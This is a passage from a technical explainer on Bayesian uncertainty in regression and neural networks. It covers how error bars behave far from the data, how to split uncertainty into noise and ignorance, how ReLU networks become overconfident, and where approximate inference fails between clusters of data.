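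When the noise variance is known, further observations never raise the predictive variance, so the variance curve after any one observation is an upper bound on the final curve. At every training input, the total predictive variance, including noise, is therefore less than twice the noise variance, $2\sigma^2$. *An upper bound on the Bayesian error bars for generalized linear regression* (Qazaz, Williams and Bishop, 1997) extended this idea to a bound that combines easily computed contributions from the individual data points.

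For regions with many data, Williams and colleagues derived an approximate rule:

$$\operatorname{Var}(f(x) \mid D) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{N\,p(x)\,V(x)},$$

where $N$ is the number of observations, $p(x)$ is the density of the inputs, and $V(x)$ is the size of the neighbourhood over which the model averages. The reason is clearest for a model that divides the inputs into separate bins and estimates one level for each. With a weak prior, the variance in a bin is $\sigma^2/n$, the familiar variance of a mean of $n$ measurements, and $n$ is roughly $N\,p(x)\,V(x)$. For smoother features the rule requires that each prediction depends mainly on nearby observations.

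Williams and colleagues checked the rule on 1,000 observations with inputs drawn from a mixture of two Gaussian distributions. Their models had 16 Gaussian, sigmoid or polynomial features plus a constant. The inverse of the variance closely followed the density of the inputs, both in these models and in a small neural network trained on 200 observations.

The variance is inversely proportional to data density only where data are plentiful, and there the effect on predictions is small, so error bars are not a general guide to where the data are. Take a bin model with noise variance 0.1 and a prior variance of 1 in each bin. Ten observations in a bin reduce its variance to 0.0099 and a hundred reduce it to 0.0010, as the inverse rule predicts. After adding noise, however, the predictive variance falls only from 0.110 to 0.101, a change that few plots would show. In an empty bin, the rule would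 give an infinite variance, but the model gives the prior variance of 1. Williams and colleagues found that the approximation breaks down at low densities, where predictions draw on observations from a wide range of inputs. Far from the data, the prior rather than the data density determines the variance.

They also describe a case in which the bound is falsely reassuring. Suppose nearly all the observations lie in one region and a single observation lies in another. The estimate of the noise variance comes almost entirely from the dense region. If the noise there is small, the model will also have narrow error bars around the isolated observation, although one measurement gives almost no information about the noise in its region. Letting the noise variance change with the input would give much wider error bars around that observation.

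### The length-scale defines what "far" means

The squared-exponential kernel has two adjustable constants, which researchers call hyperparameters:

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The *signal variance* $\sigma_f^2$ is the level at which the variance plateaus far from the data. The *length-scale* $\ell$ is roughly the distance over which the function can change substantially. Distance enters the formula only as a multiple of $\ell$, so whether an input is far from the data depends on the length-scale. With a signal variance of 1 and one observation with noise variance 0.1, the variance one unit away from the observation is 1.00 if $\ell=0.3$, 0.67 if $\ell=1$ and 0.19 if $\ell=3$.

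When the input has many dimensions, almost all points can be far from each other. Two random points in a unit cube of $D$ dimensions have an average squared distance of $D/6$. If every dimension has a length-scale of 1, the prior correlation between function values at that distance is 0.85 in two dimensions but 0.016 in fifty. So in fifty dimensions, a typical training point explains almost none of the variance at a typical test point, even though both lie inside the same cube.

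Analysts usually choose the hyperparameters by maximising the *marginal likelihood*, the probability density of the observed outcomes after averaging over all functions in the prior. With $M = K + \sigma^2 I$, its logarithm is

$$-\frac{1}{2} y^\top M^{-1} y - \frac{1}{2}\log|M| - \frac{n}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

The first term raises the marginal likelihood for settings that fit the outcomes, and the second lowers it for priors that spread their probability over many possible datasets. The second term matters because a very short length-scale can reproduce almost any data. Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, shows a nearly exact fit of this kind that does not have the highest marginal likelihood.

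*Regression* fits data drawn from a Gaussian process with a length-scale of 1, a signal standard deviation of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. With the length-scale set to 0.3, the best fit has almost no noise, and the error bars widen rapidly beside each point. With the length-scale set to 3, most of the variation is fitted as noise, with a standard deviation of 0.89. The marginal likelihood is clearly higher for the true values than for either of these fits. The fitted signal standard deviations are 1.08 and 1.16, so in this case the level at which uncertainty about the function stops growing hardly depends on the length-scale.

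The plot in that experiment spans at least ten length-scales, so the function has room to go up and down several times, which many real datasets lack. According to the Edinburgh notes, a good length-scale is often comparable to the whole range of the training inputs, because functions in many regression problems have few turning points. About two thirds of a long stretch of function would lie within one signal standard deviation of the mean, but analysts often see only a short stretch.

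Suppose that all the observations lie within one unit of each other, and that one prior has signal variance 1 and length-scale 10 while another has signal variance 4 and length-scale 20. Under both, the difference between two function values one unit apart has a standard deviation of 0.10. The curvature differs slightly, but ordinary measurement noise would hide that. The overall level of the function has a standard deviation of 1 under the first prior and 2 under the second, but the data provide in effect only one draw of that level, and a value such as 0.7 would be unremarkable under either. Yet far from the data, where the variance levels off, the 95% interval for the function is ±1.96 under the first prior and ±3.92 under the second.

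The variance far from the data is thus estimated from outcomes in the region with data, and the estimate applies farther away only because the kernel assumes that the function varies by the same amount everywhere. Those data cannot confirm this assumption, and when they cover only a fraction of a length-scale, they are weak evidence even of how the function varies within that region. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela had a more severe form of this problem with the prior variance of their extra bump, which they had to set by assumption. Maximising the marginal likelihood would typically have removed a bump far from the data, because it did not improve the fit, and the unjustifiably small error bars would have returned.

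Fitting the hyperparameters also lets the outcomes affect the width of the band, which they cannot do when the kernel is fixed. The resulting width can be misleading, because using only the best setting ignores others that fit almost as well. *Gaussian Processes and Kernels* warns that maximising the marginal likelihood can overfit, and recommends considering an average over the posterior for the hyperparameters, which requires approximation. If the two priors above had equal posterior probability, this average would give a variance of 2.5 far from the data, instead of 1 or 4. But where the data cannot distinguish the two settings, the weights in the average come mostly from the analyst's prior on the hyperparameters.

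## Splitting the variance into noise and ignorance

In linear models and in Gaussian process regression, the variance of a new observation is the noise variance plus the variance of $f(x)$. This sum is a special case of the law of total variance, which applies to any model whose predictions have a finite variance. Analysts interpret the law's two terms as noise and ignorance. The law is a theorem, but researchers disagree about whether this interpretation is correct.

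### The law of total variance

For each parameter value $\theta$, let $\mu(\theta)$ and $v(\theta)$ be the mean and variance of a new outcome $y_*$ at input $x$. The law states that

$$\operatorname{Var}(y_* \mid x, D) = \mathbb{E}[v(\theta)] + \operatorname{Var}(\mu(\theta)),$$

where $\theta$ on the right-hand side follows the posterior.

The proof splits the prediction error into two parts. Let $m$ be the posterior average of $\mu(\theta)$, which is also the predictive mean. Then

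$$y_* - m = \big(y_* - \mu(\theta)\big) + \big(\mu(\theta) - m\big).$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross term. For any fixed $\theta$, the second bracket is constant and the first averages to zero, so the cross term averages to zero. The first square averages to $v(\theta)$ for fixed $\theta$, and so to $\mathbb{E}[v(\theta)]$ over the posterior. The second square averages to $\operatorname{Var}(\mu(\theta))$.

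Haußmann and colleagues use the conventional names, aleatoric for the first term and epistemic for the second. In the example of a line fitted to three points, the aleatoric term is 1 at every input, while the epistemic term rises from 0.25 at $x=0$ to 33.6 at $x=10$. Ignorance of the intercept and slope therefore accounts for 20% of the variance at 0 and 97% at 10. If the model is right, more data could remove at most a fifth of the variance at 0 but nearly all of it at 10.

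The shares also depend on what the analyst is predicting. Take the museum analyst who saw ten artists and has a Beta(4, 16) posterior for the proportion $\pi$. The number of younger artists among the next $n$ has mean $n\pi$ and variance $n\pi(1-\pi)$, so the law gives

$$n\,\mathbb{E}[\pi(1-\pi)] + n^2 \operatorname{Var}(\pi).$$

For a single artist, the noise term is 0.152 and the ignorance term is 0.008, so ignorance makes up 5% of the variance. For 20 artists, who all share the same unknown $\pi$, both terms are 3.05, so ignorance makes up half.

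### The same split in entropy

Variance suits numerical outcomes. For categories, such as the label of an image, researchers usually measure uncertainty by *entropy*, $H = -\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when $K$ outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with base 2 it is the bit, which equals 0.69 nats. The split is

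$$H(y_*) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(y_* \mid \theta)\big] + I(y_*; \theta),$$

where every term also conditions on $x$ and the data. The left-hand side is the entropy of the posterior predictive distribution. The first term on the right is the average entropy when the parameters are known, and analysts use it as the aleatoric part. The remainder is the *mutual information*, which they use as the epistemic part. It is never negative, because mixing several distributions gives at least as much entropy as they have on average. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, describe it as the reduction in uncertainty about the outcome from knowing the parameters.

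For continuous outcomes, an integral replaces the sum, and a Gaussian with variance $v$ has entropy $\frac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e v)$. If the noise variance is $\sigma^2$ and the parameter term is $s^2$, subtracting the noise entropy from the total entropy leaves

$$I = \frac{1}{2}\ln\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

| Input | Noise variance | Parameter variance | Parameter share of variance | Mutual information (nats) |
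|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 20% | 0.11 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.25 | 76% | 0.72 |
| 10 | 1 | 33.6 | 97% | 1.77 |

Far from the data, doubling the distance quadruples the parameter variance but adds only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats of mutual information. Mutual information depends only on the ratio of parameter variance to noise variance, so changing the units of the outcome does not affect it. However, converting the outcome from metres to centimetres adds 4.6 nats to both the total entropy and the noise entropy, so reporting the epistemic part as a percentage of total entropy makes no sense for a continuous outcome.

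Mutual information is symmetric, so the 1.77 nats at $x=10$ are both the expected information about the outcome from learning the intercept and slope, and the expected information about the intercept and slope from measuring one outcome there. Researchers therefore also use mutual information to choose their next measurement.

For large datasets, Jain and Bates derive an approximation for classification, which for a yes-or-no outcome is

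$$I \approx \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{2p(1-p)}.$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability and $\operatorname{Var}(p)$ is its posterior variance. Because of the denominator, the same posterior variance gives a larger mutual information when $p$ is near 0 or 1. The variance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ if the model is well specified. For the museum posterior based on 100 artists, the mutual information is 0.0045 nats out of a total entropy of 0.446, so almost all the uncertainty about the next artist is noise.

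### When the noise level depends on the input

So far the noise has had the same variance everywhere, but many regression models estimate a separate noise variance at each input. In an ensemble, $M$ separately trained networks stand in for the posterior, and each predicts a mean and a noise variance. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) gives the usual formula, in which the aleatoric term is the average of the $M$ noise variances and the epistemic term is the variance of the $M$ means.

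Away from the data, the noise variance is now extrapolated too. Suppose the model assumes $\ln \sigma^2(x) = bx$ and the posterior for $b$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, while the true value of $b$ is 0, so the true noise variance is 1 everywhere. The aleatoric term is the posterior average of $e^{bx}$, which is $e^{0.02x^2}$. That is 1.02 at $x=1$ but 7.4 at $x=10$.

The excess at $x=10$ comes entirely from ignorance about $b$, and more data would reduce it. It nevertheless falls in the law's first term, the aleatoric one, because that term averages the noise variance over the posterior. An analyst who uses a single estimate of $b$ avoids this inflation but may badly underestimate or overestimate the noise variance. An estimate of −0.2, one standard deviation from the truth, gives a noise variance of 0.14 at $x=10$. Reporting the uncertainty about the noise variance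 separately would be more informative. In this example, the 95% credible interval for the noise variance at $x=10$ runs from 0.02 to 50.

Training creates another difficulty. In the usual objective for networks of this kind, an observation's influence on the predicted mean is inversely proportional to the predicted noise variance. A network can therefore predict high noise variance in a region it fits badly, which leaves the observations there with little influence, so the fit improves slowly. Gillis and Trappenberg point to reweighted objectives that correct this. Reweighting improves the fit where there are observations, but the noise variance elsewhere is still extrapolated.

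### Noise relative to a model

What counts as noise depends on the inputs and on the functions that the model allows. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting from price and floor area whether a house will sell within a month. Suppose that houses with the same price and floor area sell within a month 90% of the time in one district and 10% of the time in another, equally large district. Without the location, the best prediction is 50%, and the noise variance stays at 0.25 however many houses are in the data. Adding the location to the inputs reduces it to 0.09.

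"Irreducible" uncertainty is therefore irreducible only within a chosen model. Haußmann and colleagues make the same point about a die, since enough physical detail would in principle let us predict its roll. They add that a richer model cannot always remove the uncertainty, because in standard quantum mechanics no model could predict exactly when an atom will decay.

Gillis and Trappenberg call the split "a modeling convention", but it is still useful to an analyst deciding whether to collect more data of the same kind, because the epistemic term measures how much such data could help under the current model. That measure is only as reliable as the model. At $x=3$, the quadratic fitted to the three points has about twelve times the epistemic variance of the straight line.

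### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, list properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have and show that mutual information lacks some of them. One is that the measure should be largest when the learner knows nothing, which they represent by a uniform distribution over the possible probabilities. For a coin of unknown bias, the total entropy is then 1 bit, of which 0.72 bits count as noise and only 0.28, the mutual information, as ignorance. A learner who knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails knows more about it, but the mutual information is higher, at 1 bit.

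Both numbers correctly measure how much the learner would gain from knowing the bias. Learning whether a coin is two-headed or two-tailed removes all uncertainty about its next toss. Learning the bias of the unknown coin leaves an average of 0.72 bits, because the bias may turn out to be close to one half. Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics and conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. The dispute is about what "epistemic uncertainty" should mean. There is good reason to use mutual information to estimate what more data could achieve, but not to warn that the learner knows nothing.

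Wimmer and colleagues also require that the measure stay the same when a belief shifts without changing its spread. Mutual information fails this requirement, since it is 0.03 bits for a belief divided equally between probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, but 0.11 bits for one divided equally between 0 and 0.2. The variance split meets it, since the posterior variance is 0.01 in both cases. In response to the criticisms, *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposes *label-wise* measures, which apply the law of total variance to each label as a yes-or-no outcome.

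*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) adopts this variance version and states that it does not violate the proposed axioms. But variance also violates the axiom listed above that requires uncertainty to be largest under a uniform belief. The posterior variance is 0.083 for the coin of unknown bias and 0.25 for the coin with two identical sides. Both papers also claim that mutual information can fail to rise when a belief spreads out around the same mean. This is wrong because such a spread lowers the expected entropy and leaves the total entropy unchanged, so mutual information, which is the difference between them, must rise.

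A more practical criticism is that when the noise level is unknown, the aleatoric estimate depends on what the learner does not yet know. For the coin of unknown bias, the 0.72 bits are an average over possible noise levels from zero to one bit. Wimmer and colleagues tested this with classifiers trained on between 1% and 100% of the data. The true noise does not depend on the size of the training set, yet in three out of four cases the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the set grew. The three-point example avoids this problem only because it assumes that the noise variance is known.

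Wimmer and colleagues also question whether the two parts should add up to the total. They think that, with ideal measures, total and epistemic uncertainty would both start at the maximum of the same scale. Subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty would then give zero noise, even if the outcome is noisy. They suggest treating the difference as a lower bound on the noise.

### When several answers are correct

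Much of the evidence that these measures work comes from tasks where each question has one right answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, ask what happens when there are several. They define epistemic uncertainty as the error of the prediction, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of answers $p^*$ and the predicted distribution $p$:

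$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_y p^*(y)\ln\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}.$$

If only one answer is correct, this error is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. A model that spreads its probability over many answers cannot give much to the right one, so high entropy guarantees a large error. Mutual information can't exceed total entropy, so high mutual information also guarantees a large error.

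The guarantee fails when several answers are correct. A prediction of 50% for each of two answers has an error of zero if both are equally common and an error of 0.69 nats if only one is correct. No function of the prediction alone can distinguish these cases. Disagreement among the members of an ensemble adds information, but Tomov and colleagues show that it can mislead too. If every member is certain of a different answer, mutual information is at its maximum, even though the average prediction is perfect when all those answers are equally likely.

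The experiments used three families of language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Each measure's score is how often it ranked the prediction with the larger true error above the one with the smaller error, so guessing scores 0.50. Mutual information, calculated from an ensemble of three models, scored 0.85 to 0.87 on TriviaQA, whose questions have one answer. It scored 0.50 to 0.51 on 468 questions with several answers, and 0.58 to 0.60 on another 2,553 ambiguous questions. Entropy across answers with different meanings scored 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA and 0.52 to 0.59 on the 468 questions.

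Tomov and colleagues estimated the true distributions by counting how often each fact appears in English Wikipedia, but nobody has shown that language models approach those frequencies as their training data grow. Three models are also a poor approximation to a posterior. The fall in scores is large enough to cast doubt on these methods, but it is weaker evidence against mutual information calculated from an exact posterior.

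The two definitions are linked because mutual information equals the posterior average of $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p)$, where $p_\theta$ is the distribution of answers under parameter value $\theta$. A Bayesian who trusts the posterior should therefore expect an error equal to the mutual information, although the actual error may be larger or smaller. In the example where each ensemble member puts all its probability on a different answer, the answers are in fact equally likely. No member has this distribution, so a posterior over the members gives it zero probability.

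### Errors that appear in neither term

The law of total variance averages only over parameter values that the model allows, so neither term includes the error from choosing the wrong model. Haußmann and colleagues divide ignorance in machine learning into four gaps, which come from imperfect training, limited data, a model class that excludes the truth, and a change in conditions between training and use. An exact posterior measures the effect of limited data, but only under the assumption that the model class is right.

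More data can then make the reported uncertainty less appropriate. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to the outcomes 1, 0, 1 from the curve $x^2$, suppose the analyst takes each of the three measurements 100 times and gets the same outcomes. With the noise variance still set to 1, the epistemic term at $x=10$ falls from 33.6 to 0.5. The prediction moves only from 0.5 to 0.66, while the curve is at 100. The error therefore grows from 17 predictive standard deviations to 81.

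If the model estimates the noise variance instead, it counts part of the misfit as noise. Here that part is the outcomes' variance of about 0.22 around the fitted line. The measurements contain no noise, and a richer model would remove this variance.

### Giving the split a testable meaning

A forecaster is calibrated in the ordinary sense if its probabilities match how often events occur. For example, half of the cases given a 50% probability should turn out positive. This tests the total uncertainty but not how it is split between noise and ignorance. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to predictors that output a distribution over probabilities, as a Bayesian posterior does. Such a predictor is *higher-order calibrated* if, among all inputs that receive the same prediction, the predicted distribution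 matches the distribution of true probabilities.

Their example is a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a broken bone will need a cast. Suppose it gives a group of scans a 50% probability. Every scan in the group might be truly ambiguous, or half might clearly need a cast and half clearly not. With one label per scan, an observer sees the same even mixture of labels in both cases. With two independent labels per scan, such as two doctors' opinions, the observer can tell the cases apart, because the labels disagree half the time if the scans are ambiguous and never if they are clear.

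Two labels per scan are enough to test the variance split. If the true probability for a scan is $p$, its two labels disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, so half the disagreement rate in a group estimates the group's average noise variance. This estimate is 0.25 for the ambiguous scans and 0 for the clear ones. The total variance is 0.25 in both groups, so the epistemic term must be 0 for the ambiguous scans and 0.25 for the clear ones. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) also uses pairs of labels, aiming to make a predicted variance interpretable as epistemic uncertainty.

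For entropy and other measures, Ahdritz and colleagues prove that a higher-order calibrated predictor's aleatoric estimate equals the average true noise in each group. This follows because if the predicted and actual distributions over probabilities are the same, any average over them is the same. The theorem assumes nothing about the process that generates the data, whereas the Bayesian guarantee that the posterior settles on the truth requires a well-specified model. Checking the full distribution takes more labels per input. With $k$ labels, the additional discrepancy for a yes-or-no outcome is at most $1/\sqrt{k}$, so guaranteeing a discrepancy of at most 0.1 takes 100 labels.

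These data are often unavailable. A patient's health outcome, for example, occurs only once, and Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot be used in such cases. Labels from doctors who share habits may not be independent. The guarantee also holds only on average across inputs that receive the same prediction, and only for the population that supplied the labels.

The theorem also changes the meaning of the epistemic term. It now measures how much the true probabilities differ among inputs that the predictor treats alike. With unlimited data, a crude predictor's epistemic term could stay large even though the posterior variance of its parameters would go to zero.

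Heiss and colleagues adjust the two parts using ordinary data with one label per input. They scale the noise that each ensemble member predicts by one constant and the disagreement between members by another, choosing both constants to give the best probabilities on held-out data. Single labels are enough because members agree on some inputs and disagree on others, so the two constants affect the predictions differently. On text classification tasks, the method reduced the average negative log probability of the correct labels by up to 15% compared with existing methods. This supports correcting the two parts separately, but better total probabilities do not prove that each part is correct.

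### Uncertainty about the input

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, argue that even a perfect split would leave out a third source of uncertainty, namely whether the input belongs to the domain the data came from. They call this *domain uncertainty* and represent it by $p(x \mid D)$, the probability density of the input given the training data. They propose to report the joint distribution

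$$p(x, y \mid D) = p(x \mid D)\,p(y \mid x, D).$$

A Bayesian prediction usually provides only the second factor, which takes the input for granted.

Part of their argument is that disagreement between models has an upper limit. With $M$ equally weighted models, mutual information cannot exceed $\ln M$. Five lines drawn from the three-point posterior could therefore give at most 1.61 nats, while the exact value is 1.77 at $x=10$ and 6.4 at $x=1000$. In classification, the number of labels sets another limit, even for an exact posterior. Disagreement also reflects only the hypotheses in the ensemble, so if five models make the same mistake, the measured epistemic uncertainty is zero.

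Aldomà and colleagues concede that densities of complex inputs such as images are very hard to estimate, and existing models sometimes assign higher densities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. They add that one cannot tell from a low joint density whether the cause is an unusual input, noise or ignorance of the parameters. In their test, weighting predictions by the input density helped identify which ones to reject, but they used the true density, which would not be available in practice.

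Two problems remain even if the density is known. The density depends on how the analyst measures the input, because replacing $x$ by $x^3$ can change which of two inputs has the higher density. More importantly, it measures how unusual an input is, not how large the prediction error is likely to be. An input of 10 is equally unusual whether the true relationship is a straight line or a quadratic, but a linear model can be expected to predict well there only if the relationship is a straight line.

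## What happens in neural networks

A neural network learns its features from the data, whereas in the linear models and Gaussian processes so far, the analyst chose the features or the kernel in advance. The network passes the input through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum $z$ of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it, usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\max(0, z)$.

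Ordinary training finds a single setting of the weights. A Bayesian neural network has a prior on the weights and averages its predictions over the posterior. Nobody can compute that posterior exactly for a network of useful size, so it has to be approximated. If such a network is too confident away from its data, the cause may be the model itself or the approximation.

### Far from the data, a ReLU network is linear

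In a network with one input and one layer of ReLU units, each unit, $\max(0, wx+b)$, has a kink at $x=-b/w$, and is flat on one side of it and sloped on the other. Beyond the outermost kink on each side, the weighted sum of the units is a straight line.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves the general version. A ReLU network with any number of inputs and layers divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region its output is a linear function plus a constant. A straight path away from the origin cannot leave a convex region and return to it. Because there are only finitely many regions, the path must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

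A classifier computes a score for each class and assigns the class a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. In the final region, the gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to distance, so the probability of the top class tends to 1. With two classes, that probability is $\sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$, where $f$ is the difference between the scores. If $f = 2a$ at distance $a$, the classifier's confidence is 88% at a distance of 1, 99.8% at 3 and 99.9999998% at 10. Confidence tends to 1 in almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in the final region.

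Analysts often correct overconfidence by dividing all the scores by a constant, called a temperature. That does not help here, because the classifier's confidence still approaches 1 as the distance grows. With a temperature of 4, the classifier is as confident at a distance of 40 as it was at 10 without it.

The theorem applies to inputs that can be arbitrarily large. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so no image is arbitrarily far from the training images, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to images. The theorem also depends on the ReLU. In a network of localised bumps, every score goes to zero away from the data, so all classes become equally probable. Such bumps made the relevance vector machine too certain in regression, but in classification, equal scores give the most uncertain prediction possible, even when the model is certain of the scores.

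### What Gaussian uncertainty about the weights changes

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace the single setting of the weights with a Gaussian distribution. In a two-class network, the score $f(x)$ is then approximately Gaussian, with some mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, and the averaged probability is approximately

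$$\sigma\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

Uncertainty about the score moves the probability towards one half. Far from the data, the score is roughly the distance multiplied by an uncertain slope, as in a straight-line model, so its mean grows in proportion to the distance and its variance in proportion to the distance squared.

Suppose that at distance $a$ the mean is $2a$ and the variance is $a^2$. The expression in the brackets is then $2a/\sqrt{1+\pi a^2/8}$. As $a$ grows, the 1 becomes negligible and the factors of $a$ cancel. The expression tends to $2/\sqrt{\pi/8} \approx 3.19$, so the confidence approaches $\sigma(3.19)$, or about 96%.

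The exact average is slightly higher, at 97.7%. Far enough from the data, almost every draw from the distribution over the weights gives one of the classes a probability close to 1, so the average is the share of draws in which the slope is positive. Here the mean slope is two standard deviations above zero. If more data halved the standard deviation without moving the mean, the limit would rise to 99.997%. Averaging over the weights keeps the confidence below 1, but the confidence can still be very close to 1 at inputs unlike any in the training set.

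Kristiadi and colleagues prove a general upper bound on this limit and find that a Gaussian distribution over only the last layer's weights is enough for a similar bound. Their theorems do not require the Gaussian to be a posterior, so they do not establish whether its width is appropriate. When the Gaussian does approximate a posterior, a wider prior lowers confidence far from the data, but also near the data, where high confidence may be justified.

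### Cubic growth from infinitely many features

*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) attributes the remaining overconfidence to the finite number of units. A finite network has a last kink, beyond which the standard deviation of the score grows only as fast as its mean. If there were always more kinks ahead, the standard deviation would grow faster than the mean.

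To see this, place ReLU features $\max(0, x-c)$ at evenly spaced points $c$, starting at 0, and give each an independent weight with mean zero and variance equal to the spacing. The prior variance at $x$ is the sum of the squared features times these variances. As the spacing goes to zero, the sum becomes an integral:

$$\int_0^x (x-c)^2\,dc = \frac{x^3}{3}.$$

If the features stop at $c=1$, the integral also stops there and equals $x^2 - x + 1/3$ for inputs beyond 1, so it grows quadratically. At $x=100$, the variance is about 9,900 with the finite range of features and 333,333 with the infinite range. The infinite version is a Gaussian process with a cubic spline kernel, mirrored so that the variance grows in both directions.

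Kristiadi and colleagues add this process to an already trained network. The table continues the earlier example, in which the score has mean $2a$ and variance $a^2$. The last column adds $a^3/3$ to the variance.

| Distance $a$ | Single setting of the weights | Gaussian over the weights | With infinitely many extra features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% | 83% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 94% | 89% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 96% | 82% |
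| 100 | almost 100% | 96% | 63% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 96% | 54% |

Each cell gives the approximate confidence in the top class. In the last column, confidence falls towards chance, which is 50% for two classes, because the standard deviation grows as $a^{3/2}$ while the mean grows only as $a$. The fall is slow, but a larger variance for the added process would speed it up.

The added process barely changes the network's predictions near the data, so it can be attached after training. The extra uncertainty therefore comes from the prior, not from anything the network has learned. The process's variance depends on distance from the origin, so the analyst has to centre and scale the data first. If the training data form two clusters on either side of the origin, the process adds almost no uncertainty in the gap between them.

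### Approximations that miss the gap between two clusters

The most common approximations also fail in gaps of this kind. Variational inference searches a simple family of distributions over the weights for the one closest to the posterior. In the *mean-field* version, every weight has its own independent Gaussian distribution. Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random set of units for each prediction and treats the variation between predictions as uncertainty.

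*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves that in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, neither the mean-field approximation nor dropout can represent a large rise in uncertainty between two such clusters. With the mean-field approximation, if two points lie on a line through the origin and on opposite sides of it, the variance at any point on the line closer to the origin than both is at most the sum of their variances. With dropout that is not applied to the inputs, the variance anywhere between two points is at most the larger of their variances.

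The main reason is the independence of the output weights. For fixed first-layer weights, the output is a sum of hidden units $h_i(x)$ multiplied by output weights $w_i$, and its variance is

$$\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(w_i)\,h_i(x)^2$$

plus a constant. Each squared ReLU is flat and then curves upwards, so it is a convex function. A sum of convex functions is also convex, and a convex function cannot have a hump in the middle. Allowing for uncertainty in the first layer weakens the bound but does not remove it.

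Correlations between weights can make a function uncertain between the data but certain at the data. For example, three units with kinks at −1, 0 and 1 and output weights $h$, $-2h$ and $h$ add up to a tent of height $h$ at $x=0$, which is exactly zero left of −1 and right of 1. If the data lie only in those outer regions, they do not constrain $h$. If $h$ has a variance of 1, the function has a variance of 1 at $x=0$ and 0 at the data. The three weights vary a lot, but they vary together, so their effects cancel wherever there are data.

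If the weights are independent, with variances $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, the variance is $4v_1 + v_2$ at $x=1$ and $v_1$ at $x=0$, the middle of the gap. For the variance at $x=1$ to be no more than 0.01, $v_1$ can be at most 0.0025, so the standard deviation at $x=0$ is at most 0.05, instead of 1.

Convex variance can be correct, since the exact posterior for a straight line has it too. Foong and colleagues used two reference methods to examine a network's exact posterior on a dataset with two clusters. One was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a simulation method that becomes exact as the number of draws grows. The other was the Gaussian process that a network approaches as its layers become infinitely wide. The two gave almost identical results, with clearly more uncertainty between the clusters than at them. The mean-field and dropout networks showed no such increase, so the approximations caused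 the missing uncertainty.

A second hidden layer removes the mathematical obstacle, because both approximating families can then match any continuous mean and variance function as closely as desired. Training may not find such a match, however. Along the line between the clusters, the standard deviations from both methods were often ten times too small, and adding layers did not help. When Foong and colleagues started training from a solution with the right uncertainty in the gap, training removed that uncertainty, so the training objective is at least partly responsible for the error.

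Other researchers are more optimistic about deep networks. *Liberty or Depth* (2020) reports that depth increases the uncertainty between clusters of data in mean-field networks with 100 units per layer. The thesis *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) describes this increase as small with one layer and significant with three, but weaker than with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It also reports trying a range of temperatures, which change the balance between the prior and the data. Foong and colleagues kept the balance that Bayes' rule prescribes and scaled their priors differently. The two groups therefore agree that uncertainty can increase between clusters in a deep mean-field network, but the optimistic result is weaker evidence that such a network approximates its own posterior.

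The Laplace approximation, an older method, fits a Gaussian distribution at the best setting of the weights, using the curvature of the log posterior there. This can preserve correlations between weights. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that a version that also treats the network as linear in its weights represented the uncertainty between clusters far better than mean-field inference. However, it is harder to apply to large networks.

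These errors matter when researchers use the variance to choose their next measurements. Foong and colleagues tried this on a naval dataset with 14 inputs and 11,934 observations. Each method started with five random observations and then added the observation with the highest predictive variance, repeating this step 50 times. The table compares the resulting test error with the error from choosing observations at random. Always predicting the average outcome would give an error of about 1.

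| Method | One hidden layer, chosen by variance | One hidden layer, random | Four hidden layers, chosen by variance | Four hidden layers, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process limit | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
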